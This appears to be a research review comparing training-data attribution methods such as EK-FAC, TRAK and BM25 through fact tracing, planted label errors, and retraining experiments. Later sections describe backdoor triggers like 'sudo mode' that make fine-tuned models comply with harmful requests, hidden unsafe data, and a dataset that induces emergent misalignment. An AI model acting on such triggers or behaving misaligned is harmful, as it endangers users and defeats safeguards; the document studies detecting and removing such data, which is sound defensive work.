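This also limits their retraining check, in which they removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity. The retrained model gave the replacement for 17.9% of the queries with BM25's choices removed, 15.5% with EK-FAC's and 13.3% with representation similarity's. With 25 queries, the difference between BM25 and EK-FAC is less than one query. Much of the drop from the original 100% may have nothing to do with the removals, because the queries were the ones on which one particular model consistently gave the replacement, and another model trained on the same data might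 have given it less often. Retraining with nothing removed would show how much of the drop this explains.

### Changing one property at a time

In their Controlled Attribution Benchmark, Yu and colleagues varied one factor at a time. For the first task, they taught the 4-billion-parameter model 50 invented functions, each of which returns the same value for every input. A language model wrote the training documents in seven styles, such as tutorials and test files. The queries use the sentence pattern "The output of … is", which never appears in these documents.

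Some versions add distractors, which are one-line statements that use exactly the query's format but are about a different function. The table shows the share of a fact's $N$ documents that each method ranked in its top $N$. A random ranking would score 0.02 without distractors and 0.01 with them.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 10 documents | 50 documents | 50 documents, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
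| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| TRAK, 4,000 dimensions | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| TRAK, 126,976 dimensions | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Representation similarity | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Much of TRAK's collapse came from a random projection that kept too few dimensions. With more dimensions, its recall at 50 documents per fact was 0.51 instead of 0.07, slightly above EK-FAC's. EK-FAC was far better than Grad-Dot at every size, so the curvature correction clearly helped in this test.

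Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps at about 1,000, so the model saw each document 200 times when each fact had one document but only four times when each fact had 50. Some of the decline could therefore come from the model seeing each document fewer times rather than from redundancy.

Each distractor ends with the same value as the function in the query, so it trains the model to produce that value after the words "The output of … is". The benchmark counts distractors as irrelevant because they state nothing about the function, but they may still raise the probability of the answer. If they do, a method that ranks them highly has correctly identified a cause of the answer, even though they don't state the fact. Retraining without the distractors would test this.

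In a second task, the model learned invented rules for sorting objects into two queues. The gradient methods did worse here. EK-FAC's recall averaged 0.19, while BM25's was 1.00. Yu and colleagues attribute BM25's success to the distinctive function names and rule words that each query shares with its documents, and they call for future datasets where word overlap is not a reliable shortcut. BM25's scores on this benchmark therefore do not show how well it would find a fact that a document states in different words.

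### Why the gradients missed the evidence

To find the cause of the failures, Yu and colleagues split each document's score into contributions from individual tokens. The evidence was in a few tokens, such as the function's value, and two features of the standard calculation obscured it.

The first is averaging. A document of about 240 tokens may state the value in only a few places, and the average mixes these with many irrelevant tokens. The second is the cross-entropy loss. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a token in the training document, then

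$$\nabla_\theta\big(-\log p\big)=(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big).$$

The gradient of the loss on the right, the negative log-odds, has the same direction but lacks the factor $1-p$. This factor is 0.01 for a token that the model predicts with probability 0.99, and 0.80 for an uncertain filler word with probability 0.20. With this factor, the tokens that state the value contribute less to the document's score the better the model has learned the value.

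The fix uses negative log-odds gradients for the training documents and averages only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each. In one trained model, with 50 documents per fact and distractors, Grad-Dot's recall was 0.01 with the standard calculation. Changing only the averaging raised it to 0.30, changing only the loss raised it to 0.35, and changing both raised it to 1.00. After the fix, Grad-Dot and EK-FAC both had nearly perfect recall on the function task, so EK-FAC's curvature correction no longer made a difference. On the sorting rules, EK-FAC still scored higher, at 0.55 against 0.31 for Grad-Dot.

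Document length explains part of the failure with distractors. A distractor has about 12 tokens, so dividing each document's score by its length favours the distractor over a document twenty times as long. When Yu and colleagues summed EK-FAC's token scores instead of averaging them, its mean recall with distractors rose from 0.06 to 0.44 with no change to the loss.

With the factor $1-p$ removed, the score no longer estimates the quantity that the influence formula defines. The model was trained with cross-entropy loss, under which slightly increasing the weight of a confidently predicted token has little effect. The new score nevertheless credits documents whose content the model has already learned. This suits someone looking for the source of a fact, but only retraining can show whether the score predicts the effect of deleting documents.

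### Removing the documents and retraining

Yu and colleagues ran that test on FTRACE-TREX with mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model. They chose 50 facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. The corpus contained 11,522 examples annotated as stating one of these facts, about 230 per fact. They removed this number of examples according to each method's ranking and fine-tuned again, with eight seeds for the gradient methods and three for the other two removals. Models retrained on the full data answered 86% of the facts correctly, and the table shows how far accuracy fell from that level after each removal.

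| Examples removed | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share of each fact's annotated examples removed | Drop on other facts of the same type (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotated examples | 9 | 100% | 1.1 |
| BM25's choices | 15 | 76% | 2.4 |
| TRAK's choices, standard | 8 | 13% | 4.2 |
| TRAK's choices, with log-odds | 40 | 24% | 11.7 |
| Grad-Dot's choices, standard | 7 | 8% | 3.1 |
| Grad-Dot's choices, both changes | 23 | 18% | 7.7 |
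| EK-FAC's choices, standard | 30 | 17% | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC's choices, both changes | 46 | 28% | 13.9 |

The standard EK-FAC scores were already twice as effective as BM25 at finding examples whose removal changes the answers. With the fix, the drop after removal grew from 30 to 46 points. Most of this gain came from changing the loss, since log-odds without token selection gave a 44-point drop. The removals also damaged answers about other facts of the same type, such as other people's birthplaces, by about a third as much. Some of the highest-ranked examples therefore seem to teach how to answer a type of question rather than one particular fact.

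Removing every annotated statement still left the models with about 77% accuracy. Park and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 2023, when removing the documents TRAK selected hurt accuracy more than removing those BM25 selected. They suggest that the annotations may contain errors, that the model may combine facts from several documents, or that it may learn from the grammatical structure of the abstracts rather than their meaning. The model may also have partly known some of the facts before fine-tuning and needed only practice with the question format to produce them. In that case, a document in the fine-tuning data could state a fact without being the reason the model knows it.

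The advantage that Park and colleagues found for TRAK disappeared in Yu and colleagues' later experiment, where removing the examples selected with standard TRAK caused a smaller drop than removing those selected with BM25. Park and colleagues had averaged TRAK over ten models, while Yu and colleagues used one. Park and colleagues had also removed the 500 highest-ranked examples for each fact, so the total differed between methods depending on how much the lists for different facts overlapped. Yu and colleagues removed the same total for every method, because in their runs the earlier procedure would have removed between 4,800 and 18,200 examples depending on the method.

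Removing 11,522 random examples of the same types of fact, as a further control, would help to interpret EK-FAC's 46-point drop. If this also caused a large drop, much of EK-FAC's success would come from recognising the type of question. The exact sizes of the drops are also uncertain, because there are only 50 facts and averaging over seeds does not account for the choice of facts.

### Documents that look right but lack the answer

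Rare names make the right document easy to find by keyword search, so another approach adds documents that contain the right names but not the answer. For *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about fictional things and continued pretraining nine open-weight models on them. For each article they also wrote paraphrases, which count as correct sources, and "anti-documents", which keep the article's topic, names and style but delete or change the facts needed to answer the questions.

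The questions came in a direct form and four disguised forms, such as inside a role-play or surrounded by irrelevant text. A ranking counted as a success if any correct source appeared in the top ten. The paper calls this recall at 10, but it is easier to achieve than recall over all the correct documents. The table averages the success rates over the nine models. For the baseline, it uses the best of eleven text-retrieval methods, chosen separately for each model and type of question.

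| Question | Best baseline | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Words replaced | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |

SteerFuse combines a text search with a comparison between the model's internal activations on a document and the output weights of the words in the model's answer. ScoringModel is a small network trained to match answers with their source documents. Its training included anti-documents as examples of wrong sources, and the test also contains anti-documents, though with different articles. Most of the baselines were general-purpose search tools without this training. The comparison therefore shows that training a ranker for this task works well, but not how much of the gain comes from using information from inside the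 model. For SteerFuse, about 96% of the improvement from combining the two signals came from the text search.

The eleven baselines included neither BM25 nor any gradient method, so these results can't be used to rank influence functions. Most of the baselines compare the meaning of texts. Two use MinHash to estimate word overlap, and these almost never found a source for the two largest models. MinHash compares whole sets of word sequences, so it gives a short answer and a long article a low similarity score even if the article contains the answer. BM25, which gives more weight to rare words, might have done much better.

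The anti-documents strictly test whether a method finds the document that states the answer. They are less suitable for testing causation. An anti-document in the training data could affect the model's answer by making an invented name more familiar, yet the benchmark would count ranking that document highly as an error. Li and colleagues therefore describe a high rank as evidence that a document supports the response, not as proof that the document caused it.

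## Testing by detecting mislabelled, unsafe or same-class examples

Fact tracing requires a list of the documents that state each fact. To avoid compiling one, researchers can flip some labels or add some harmful examples, train a model, and check whether an attribution method ranks these examples highly. If the data are already sorted into classes, they can instead check whether the method ranks training examples from the same class as the test example highly. These tests are popular because they need only one trained model, whereas a linear datamodeling score can require hundreds. Quanda, a toolkit by Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024), collects tests of this kind.

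### Mislabelled examples

Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model to detect spam in 4,147 emails, after flipping the labels of a random 10%. They then simulated a person who checks the emails in order of their scores and corrects any flipped label. They scored each email by its influence on its own loss, known as self-influence:

$$s(z)=\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

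Dividing $s(z)$ by the number of training examples estimates how much the loss on $z$ would rise if the model were trained without $z$. Pruthi and colleagues explain that a mislabelled example should score highly because it is an outlier that supports its own wrong label. Across 40 repeats with different flips, checking the emails with the highest self-influence first found the flipped labels faster than starting with the highest training loss or checking in random order.

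In logistic regression, the difference between self-influence and loss is easy to see. If the model gives probability $p$ to an email's label, the loss is $-\log p$ and the self-influence is

$$s=(1-p)^2\,x^{\top}H^{-1}x,$$

where $x$ lists the email's word counts. The factor $x^{\top}H^{-1}x$ is large for unusual emails. Suppose that an ordinary email has $p=0.3$ and a factor of 1, while an unusual one has $p=0.6$ and a factor of 10. The ordinary email has the higher loss (1.20 against 0.51), but the unusual one has the higher self-influence (1.6 against 0.49). If the unusual email is mislabelled and the model has partly memorised it, self-influence finds an error that the loss obscures. If its label is correct, the person checking it wastes time.

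Later papers report high detection rates, but these are little evidence of whether loss alone would do as well. Bae and colleagues found over 80% of the mislabelled examples in a corrupted version of MNIST by checking 20% of the data, and compared this with checking in random order. Jørgensen (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, flipped 20% of the labels in one class of MNIST and detected nearly 90% of the flipped labels with a simple diagonal approximation of the Hessian. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) gives theoretical reasons for preferring self-influence to loss. By contrast, *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) includes loss in its comparison as a "simple but effective" baseline.

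Held-out loss, from a model that did not train on the example, is a better baseline than training loss, because a model can memorise a wrong label and so lower its training loss on that example. Held-out loss is closely related to self-influence, which estimates the gap between an example's held-out loss and its training loss. Five-fold cross-validation gives the held-out loss of every training example in five training runs.

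*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) found that ranking text examples by held-out loss beat more complex error detectors. The main comparison was with Confident Learning, which adjusts a model's predicted probabilities using an estimate of how often labels are wrong. The paper did not mainly compare held-out loss with influence functions, so it is still unclear whether self-influence finds errors that held-out loss misses. Koh and Liang found that self-influence had an advantage over training loss in one linear model.

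Random flips are also easier to find than human mistakes. Chong and colleagues compared the two in a dataset of tweets with part-of-speech labels. Random errors had distinctively high losses, while the losses of human errors overlapped much more with those of correct labels. It is also harder to say what counts as an error in real data. Crowd workers checked 1,310 film reviews that Confident Learning had flagged and judged the original label correct in 769 cases. Detection rates for random flips therefore probably overestimate how well a method would work on a real dataset. Pruthi and colleagues made their test more realistic by replacing each label they changed with the wrong label to which a model trained on clean data gave the highest probability.

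A more basic limitation is that self-influence involves no separate query. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) points out that gradient-based self-influence in effect measures the size of each example's gradient. A method can therefore pass this test without being able to connect a training example to any other output. Grad-Cos cannot be tested this way, because the cosine of a gradient with itself is always 1.

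### Same-class examples and randomised weights

Grad-Cos performs best in a different test. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) studied which training example to show a user as the explanation for a prediction. They required the highest-scoring example to belong to the class the model predicted, since a picture of a dog makes little sense as an explanation for the prediction "cat".

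In a harder version, they randomly merged the original classes into two large ones and trained the model to tell only these two apart. To pass the test, the highest-scoring example had to come from the same original class as the query. If cats and frogs were both in class A, a frog would be a wrong answer for a cat.

They also checked whether the scores depend on what the model has learned by computing them with the trained model and again with random weights, then comparing the two rankings. A method fails this randomisation test if the rankings are similar, because it would give much the same explanations for a model that had learned nothing. BM25 would fail because it never uses the model.

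The experiments used logistic regression and neural networks on six image, text and tabular datasets. The table shows the average share of queries for which the top example was correct.

| Method | Same class | Same original class after merging | Randomisation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 | Passed |
| Influence function, normalised for length | 0.779 | 0.659 | Passed |
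| Grad-Dot | 0.701 | 0.403 | Passed |
| Grad-Cos | 0.996 | 0.753 | Passed |
| Representation similarity (cosine), last hidden layer | 0.888 | 0.636 | Passed |
| Representation similarity (cosine), all hidden layers | 0.871 | 0.738 | Failed |
| Cosine similarity of the raw inputs | 0.669 | 0.621 | Failed |

Influence functions did badly mainly because a few training examples with very large gradients ranked highest for many queries, whatever their class. An example whose gradient has length 50 and a cosine of 0.05 with the query gradient scores higher than one with length 1 and a cosine of 0.9. Normalising for gradient length doubled the influence function's success rate on the same-class test. Also dropping the Hessian raised the rate from 0.779 to 0.996.

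This does not mean that the Hessian makes estimates of influence worse. A training example's gradient depends directly on its label, and in two-class logistic regression with no negative inputs, the labels determine the sign of the score if the Hessian is left out. Every example of the query's class then appears helpful, and every other example appears harmful. Koh and Liang found that this pattern was wrong for handwritten 1s and 7s. When they used influence functions to explain why a neural network recognised a picture of a fish, some of the most helpful training images were of dogs. Such a result would fail the same-class test even if retraining confirmed it.

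Hanawa and colleagues present the class tests as minimum requirements for plausibility (whether users find an explanation convincing). They link only the randomisation test to faithfulness (whether an explanation reflects how the model works), but that test is easy to pass, since scores drawn at random for each model would pass it.

### Harmful examples, classes and triggers in language models

Li and colleagues applied similar tests to language models in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, which appeared in the EMNLP Findings in November 2025. They fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, two models from 2023 and 2024 with about 7 billion parameters, using LoRA. The evaluation had three tasks:

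- Harmful data: find 20 harmful instructions and responses among 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones, given a harmful response from the fine-tuned model. (These counts come from the results table; the paper's text gives other numbers for the larger sets.)
- Classes: find training examples of the query's type in datasets with five emotions, ten ways of rewriting a sentence or ten kinds of arithmetic problem.
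- Backdoors: find training examples with the query's trigger, a phrase such as "sudo mode" that makes the model comply with harmful requests.

The study compared representation similarity with Grad-Dot and two influence functions, LiSSA and DataInf. LiSSA approximates the inverse Hessian step by step, while DataInf inverts a small matrix for each example and averages the results. For Llama2-7b, the table shows the percentage of top-ranked examples that were of the right type.

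| Task | Grad-Dot | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 50% of the set | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful data, 8% of the set | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Rewriting sentences | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Backdoor, one trigger | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Backdoor, five triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

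The results for Mistral-7b were similar overall. Representation similarity did less well at finding all the harmful examples. When these made up 8% of the data, its top 20 contained 51% of them for Llama2-7b and 16% for Mistral-7b. The gradient methods found 10–14%.

When harmful data were rare, a random choice would have been right 8% of the time, and Grad-Dot and LiSSA did far worse than that on Llama2-7b. On Mistral-7b, both were right 21% of the time. For a response about insider trading, the top-ranked example was an explanation of linear regression. A few examples with large gradients may have dominated the rankings, as in Hanawa and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues did not test Grad-Cos or EK-FAC, so we can't tell from their results whether normalising for gradient length or using a better curvature approximation would have helped.

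They also fine-tuned models on the examples that each method ranked highest. The examples ranked highest by representation similarity made better training sets for the emotion and rewriting tasks, and all the methods did equally well on arithmetic. This is evidence that the scores are useful for selecting data, but it does not test whether they predict the effect of removing an example.

### Three proposed causes

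Li and colleagues first blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian. They argue that a LoRA model's Hessian has low rank, meaning that the loss curves in only a few directions. They conclude that the damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and has little effect on the ranking. But the inverse can still have a large effect in the directions where the loss curves. With damping of 0.1, it multiplies a gradient by 10 in a flat direction and by about 0.1 in a direction with curvature 10. The series in their proof converges only if every curvature is smaller than the damping, which low rank does not guarantee.

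A simpler explanation for the similar results of LiSSA and Grad-Dot may be that Li and colleagues ran LiSSA for only 10 steps, while Koh and Liang had used 5,000 in their logistic regression test. Each step adds a term to the sum $\sum_i(1-h)^i$, which approaches $1/h$ for a direction with curvature $h$. After 10 steps, the sum is 10.5 for $h=0.01$ and 10.9 for $h=0.001$, instead of 100 and 1,000. If the curvatures were this small, LiSSA would have weighted directions almost equally, as Grad-Dot does.

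The second proposed cause is uncertain convergence. During fine-tuning, the gradient methods' accuracy was poor and unstable across checkpoints, while representation similarity stayed accurate. The instability is a practical drawback when choosing a checkpoint, but it could also come from outlier gradients.

The third cause, which Li and colleagues consider the most fundamental, is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which may not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama2-7b on either harmful or harmless data moved its parameters by a distance of about 0.13, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by 91 percentage points with the harmful data and by 0.24 points with the harmless data.

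This comparison does not show a fault in the definition, because the influence formula accounts for the direction of the parameter change by multiplying the change by the query gradient. If the query depends only on the first of two parameters, a change of 0.13 affects the query only when it is made to that parameter. A mismatch could still arise if the query, such as the loss on one response, measures the behaviour of interest poorly.

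### Do these tasks favour similarity?

In all three tasks, the correct examples are visibly the same type as the query. The harmful responses share a topic and style, the rewriting tasks repeat the same operation, and the backdoor examples contain the query's trigger phrase. Representation similarity can find them by type alone, without any information about their effect on the model. A keyword search might also have found the triggers, but the study did not include one.

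When there are several triggers, the scoring may also penalise correct attributions. Every trigger leads to the same behaviour, so an example with "do anything now" could help teach the model to comply after "sudo mode", but the test counts that attribution as an error. The published accuracies do not separate such cases from attributions to unrelated examples.

The harmful-data result is more convincing. Fine-tuning on harmless data alone left the success rate of harmful requests at 0.48%, while the mixture with 8% harmful data raised it to 90%. As a group, the harmful examples were therefore necessary for the behaviour, and ranking an explanation of linear regression above all of them is very likely an error. This is good evidence against these implementations in this setting, but it does not show that representation similarity reflects causal influence.

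Jiao and colleagues made the shortcut harder to use in DATE-LM. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and used other unsafe examples as queries. In a second version, they added safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the average area under the precision-recall curve. This area is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above all the others, and a random ranking gives less than about 0.01. The gradient and representation scores come from Llama-3.2-1B.

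| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 0.550 | 0.302 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| Grad-Sim | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| Representation similarity | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Wildguard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Representation similarity lost about a fifth of its score on this model, and on Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 0.989 to 0.585. Much of its success without look-alikes therefore seems to have come from style or topic. But EK-FAC lost nearly half of its score, so the look-alikes did not reveal an advantage for influence functions. Training on a refusal should normally make an unsafe response less likely, so a good signed estimate of influence should rank the refusal near the bottom.

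Length normalisation again mattered more than curvature, since Grad-Sim beat EK-FAC in both versions. Representation similarity did not always score highest; on Pythia-1B, the gradient-based method LESS did slightly better, both with and without look-alikes.

Wildguard and Llama-Guard are language models trained to recognise unsafe content. They classify each example by its content, so they can filter a dataset without any information about the model trained on it. However, three other moderation systems scored below EK-FAC when there were no look-alikes. Classifiers also need a category defined in advance, and they cannot explain unexpected behaviour that no classifier covers.

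### From planted examples to causes

Treating these tests as evidence about influence requires an argument with three steps:

1. The planted examples are bad, and the others are not.
2. Bad examples cause the bad behaviour.
3. A good attribution method therefore ranks the planted examples first.

Real datasets already contain labelling errors, so researchers who flip labels to test a detector may not know every wrong label. Chong and colleagues cite estimated error rates of 1–5% for common benchmarks. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* gives examples of ambiguous MNIST images, such as a "3" that looks more like an 8. Suppose researchers flip 1,000 labels in a set of 10,000, and 3% of the other labels were already wrong. A perfect detector would rank all 1,270 errors above the correct labels, in no particular order. Its top 1,000 would contain only about 787 of the planted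 errors, so it would appear to have missed about a fifth of them.

The evidence that bad examples cause bad model behaviour is stronger for harmful data than for random label errors. Li and colleagues showed that a small group of harmful examples changed the model's behaviour, but this does not establish how much each example contributed. Random label errors may have little effect even as a group. In Chong and colleagues' tests, a language model's true accuracy stayed high when up to 20% of the labels were random, so an example can be mislabelled without causing any error that a user would notice.

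Even if the planted examples cause the behaviour, other examples may matter more for a particular query, and an accurate method would score lower because it ranked those first. A method can also score well without estimating causation, since Wildguard, a safety classifier, can find unsafe examples without access to the trained model. A good score supports the claim that the method is useful for finding that kind of example, provided that the planted examples resemble real ones and the method beats ranking by loss or using a classifier. A score far below chance can reveal outlier gradients or a faulty approximation.

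Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested whether finding planted label errors predicts better accuracy after retraining. They added label noise to eight language-understanding datasets, removed the 30% of examples with the lowest influence scores, and retrained four language models. The share of planted errors among the removed examples usually correlated moderately to strongly with the final accuracy, but many of the correlations were between 0.5 and 0.7, which they consider too low for the detection rate to reliably replace retraining in every setting. On Llama-3.2-1B, no influence method did better than removing examples at random, even when it removed a large share of the mislabelled ones.

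## Testing by changing the training data and retraining

People usually look for influential examples because they want to train a better model. Researchers can test whether attribution scores help with this by using them to choose which examples to keep, delete or rewrite, then retraining on the changed data and measuring the result. This directly tests the utility claim. Deleting examples also tests the counterfactual claim, because the influence formula predicts the effect.

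Training on less data can change a model's behaviour no matter which examples are removed. These tests therefore need a random control, in which researchers make the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen examples.

### Selecting data for fine-tuning

LESS, which Xia, Malladi and colleagues introduced in 2024, selects fine-tuning data for a particular task, given a few examples of that task. It works as follows:

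1. Fine-tune the model briefly with LoRA on a small random sample of the data, saving several checkpoints.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of every candidate example and rescale it in the way the Adam optimiser would.
3. Shrink the gradients by random projection.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between each candidate's gradient and the gradients of the task examples, and average it over the checkpoints.
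5. Fine-tune the original model on the candidates with the highest scores.

LESS doesn't use the inverse Hessian. Its results are therefore evidence about gradient similarity, and they bear only indirectly on influence functions.

In 2025, Jiao and colleagues compared LESS with other methods in DATE-LM's fine-tuning test. They used each method to choose 10,000 of 200,000 instruction-response pairs, guided by 8 or 100 examples from the target task, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the chosen data. The target tasks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school maths problems) and BBH (difficult reasoning problems). RDS+ is a form of representation similarity that averages the last layer's activations over all tokens, weighted by position. The last column of the table shows compute relative to random selection.

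| Selection | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, first draw | 60.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 1× |
| Random, second draw | 59.4 | 60.1 | 66.3 | 1× |
| Random, third draw | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.3 | 1× |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 1× |
| Representation similarity | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 6× |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6× |
| Grad-Sim | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11× |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11× |

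On MMLU, the scores of the three random selections had a standard deviation of about 0.75 points. LESS was within their range, Grad-Sim was 1.8 points below their average, and RDS+ was 2.2 points above it. LESS was slightly below the random average on all three tasks, although it took 11 times as much compute.

Even RDS+'s lead is uncertain, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. A t-test that assumes all the selections are equally noisy gives this lead a p-value of about 0.12. Of the 15 differences between a selection method and the random average, only BM25's lower score on BBH has a p-value below 0.05. One such result in 15 would not be surprising even if no method had any effect.

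The test also used a simplified version of LESS. To compare the gradient methods fairly, Jiao and colleagues used one checkpoint instead of the original three and left out the random projection. The original version might have done better, but with more computation.

### Diversity steps and fair comparisons

The highest-scoring examples often resemble each other, so many selection methods add a step to make the chosen data more varied. Jiao and colleagues point out that researchers often apply this step only to the method they are proposing, so an improvement caused by more varied data may be wrongly attributed to the method's scores.

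For their pretraining test, they gave every method the same diversity step, which adds random noise to the scores before choosing the top examples. A temperature setting controls the amount of noise, and a very high temperature makes the selection almost random. They tuned the temperature separately for each method and found that a poor setting could make an attribution method worse than random selection.

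Tuning changed the result of one published comparison. MATES trains a small network to predict how much one training step on a document would reduce the loss on a reference text. The MATES paper compared it with Grad-Sim without tuning Grad-Sim's temperature. After Jiao and colleagues tuned both methods, MATES was 0.20 points ahead of Grad-Sim at an early stage of pretraining and 0.13 points behind at a later one.

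In the later-stage test, each method chose 100,000 of a million web documents to train a billion-parameter model on for its next 200 steps. Random selection gave an average accuracy of 49.83% over seven tests, while BM25 and Grad-Sim both gave 50.26%. Repeating a run with a different seed changed the average by no more than 0.1 points, so these gains are small but probably real. The best result, 50.63%, came from a classifier that rates how educational each document is.

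Jiao and colleagues also selected documents by measuring the effect of one training step on each, which removes any estimation error. This took far more compute and reached only 50.36%, so more accurate attribution would have helped little. The weakness was probably the query, the loss on a single reference dataset (LAMBADA), because lowering that loss is only loosely related to doing well on the seven tests.

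Prompting a language model may also be a way to select data with less compute. In *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*, Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on data selected this way gave results comparable to fine-tuning on data selected by gradient-based attribution. The two approaches agreed well when the training data resembled the target task in type and content.

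### Removing documents from an assistant's training data

Selection tests measure whether chosen training data improves an ability, but developers may also hope to reduce a behaviour by deleting the documents that cause it. Rosser and Lee tested this in a July 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They took OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, at the stage just before the fine-tuning that turns it into an assistant, and fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the official fine-tuning data.

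They chose seven behaviours that differed between the models before and after fine-tuning:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user.

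Four kinds of method ranked all the documents for each behaviour. The influence-function method was EK-FAC. A probe scored each document by how closely its activations matched those of responses that showed the behaviour. An activation method compared how fine-tuning had changed the model's activations on each document with how it had changed them on questions that bring out the behaviour. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated how much each document might encourage the behaviour.

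Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% or 25% of documents and fine-tuned again from the same starting point. For most behaviours, no method reduced the behaviour more than removing the same number of random documents did. Refusal was the exception, and removing the documents chosen by the probe or the language-model judge reduced it the most.

The result for validating feelings is especially surprising. Only about 50 of the 25,000 documents (0.2%) contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Removing 2,500 documents, 50 times as many, did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often.

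Researchers should also measure behaviours they did not target, because a drop in the targeted behaviour can come from a failed training run. This happened in a test that removed the documents chosen by the probe for ethical frameworks. The retrained model showed less of that behaviour, but it also scored like the model before fine-tuning on all the other behaviours. The training run had largely failed to produce an assistant, so the drop was no evidence that the probe had found the right documents.

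### A test with a known cause

A method that finds nothing in this setting might be unable to find anything in any setting. Rosser and Lee checked this with a positive control, a dataset in which they knew which documents caused the behaviour. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the mixture, but not on the ordinary conversations alone, caused emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad examples in a narrow subject also gives harmful answers on other subjects.

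Each method then removed 6,000 of the 12,000 documents. The "oracle" used the true labels to remove all the financial advice. The last column of the table shows how much of the difference between random removal and the oracle each method achieved.

| Documents removed | Financial advice among them | Misaligned answers after retraining | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.72% | – |
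| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% | 0% |
| EK-FAC's choices | 70.8% | 12.15% | 13% |
| Activation method's choices | 67.6% | 6.14% | 56% |
| Probe's choices | 76.4% | 2.65% | 81% |
| Language-model judge's choices | 97.3% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Oracle | 100% | 0.00% | 100% |

Removing the documents selected with EK-FAC reduced misaligned answers by about a third, but removing random documents produced most of the same drop, even though it left the proportions of the two kinds of document almost unchanged.

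Each rate comes from 800 answers, 100 to each of eight questions. If the answers were independent, the difference of 1.79 percentage points between EK-FAC and random removal would have a standard error of 1.68 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is greater, because answers to the same question are related and retraining adds variation. The leads of the probe and the judge are many times larger than the 1.68-point standard error.

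EK-FAC removed 4,249 of the financial advice examples and the activation method removed 4,058, but the model retrained after EK-FAC's removals gave twice as many misaligned answers. Counting the planted examples each method found would therefore have ranked the two methods in the wrong order. The financial examples probably differ in how much they contribute to misalignment, and EK-FAC may have missed many of those that contribute most.

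This result is evidence against the counterfactual claim, at least for these EK-FAC scores. EK-FAC did better in Yu and colleagues' fact-tracing experiment, where removing the examples it selected lowered accuracy twice as much as removing those selected by BM25. Its weak result here could be due to a poor match between the query and the misaligned behaviour, or to a poor choice of damping. The formula also assumes a small change to the training data, whereas this experiment removed half of it. However, the other methods did better with the same amount removed.

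### Two readings of a null result

When removing the top documents has no more effect than removing random ones, there are two main explanations. The attribution method may have ranked the wrong documents first, or there may be no small set of documents whose removal would change the behaviour.

The positive control helps to distinguish these explanations. The judge and the probe found the known cause in the control, so their failure on the assistant behaviours is some evidence that those behaviours have no small set of causes. EK-FAC barely passed the control, if at all, so its failure is much weaker evidence.

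The control was also easier than the main task. Half of its documents came from one distinctive source, and the methods could remove as many documents as that source contained. The judge used almost the same prompt in the main experiment as in the control. The prompt told it to ignore a document's topic and look for signs such as excessive compliance, deference and hedging. Those signs fit bad financial advice better than bold text, so the judge may have missed relevant documents in the main experiment.

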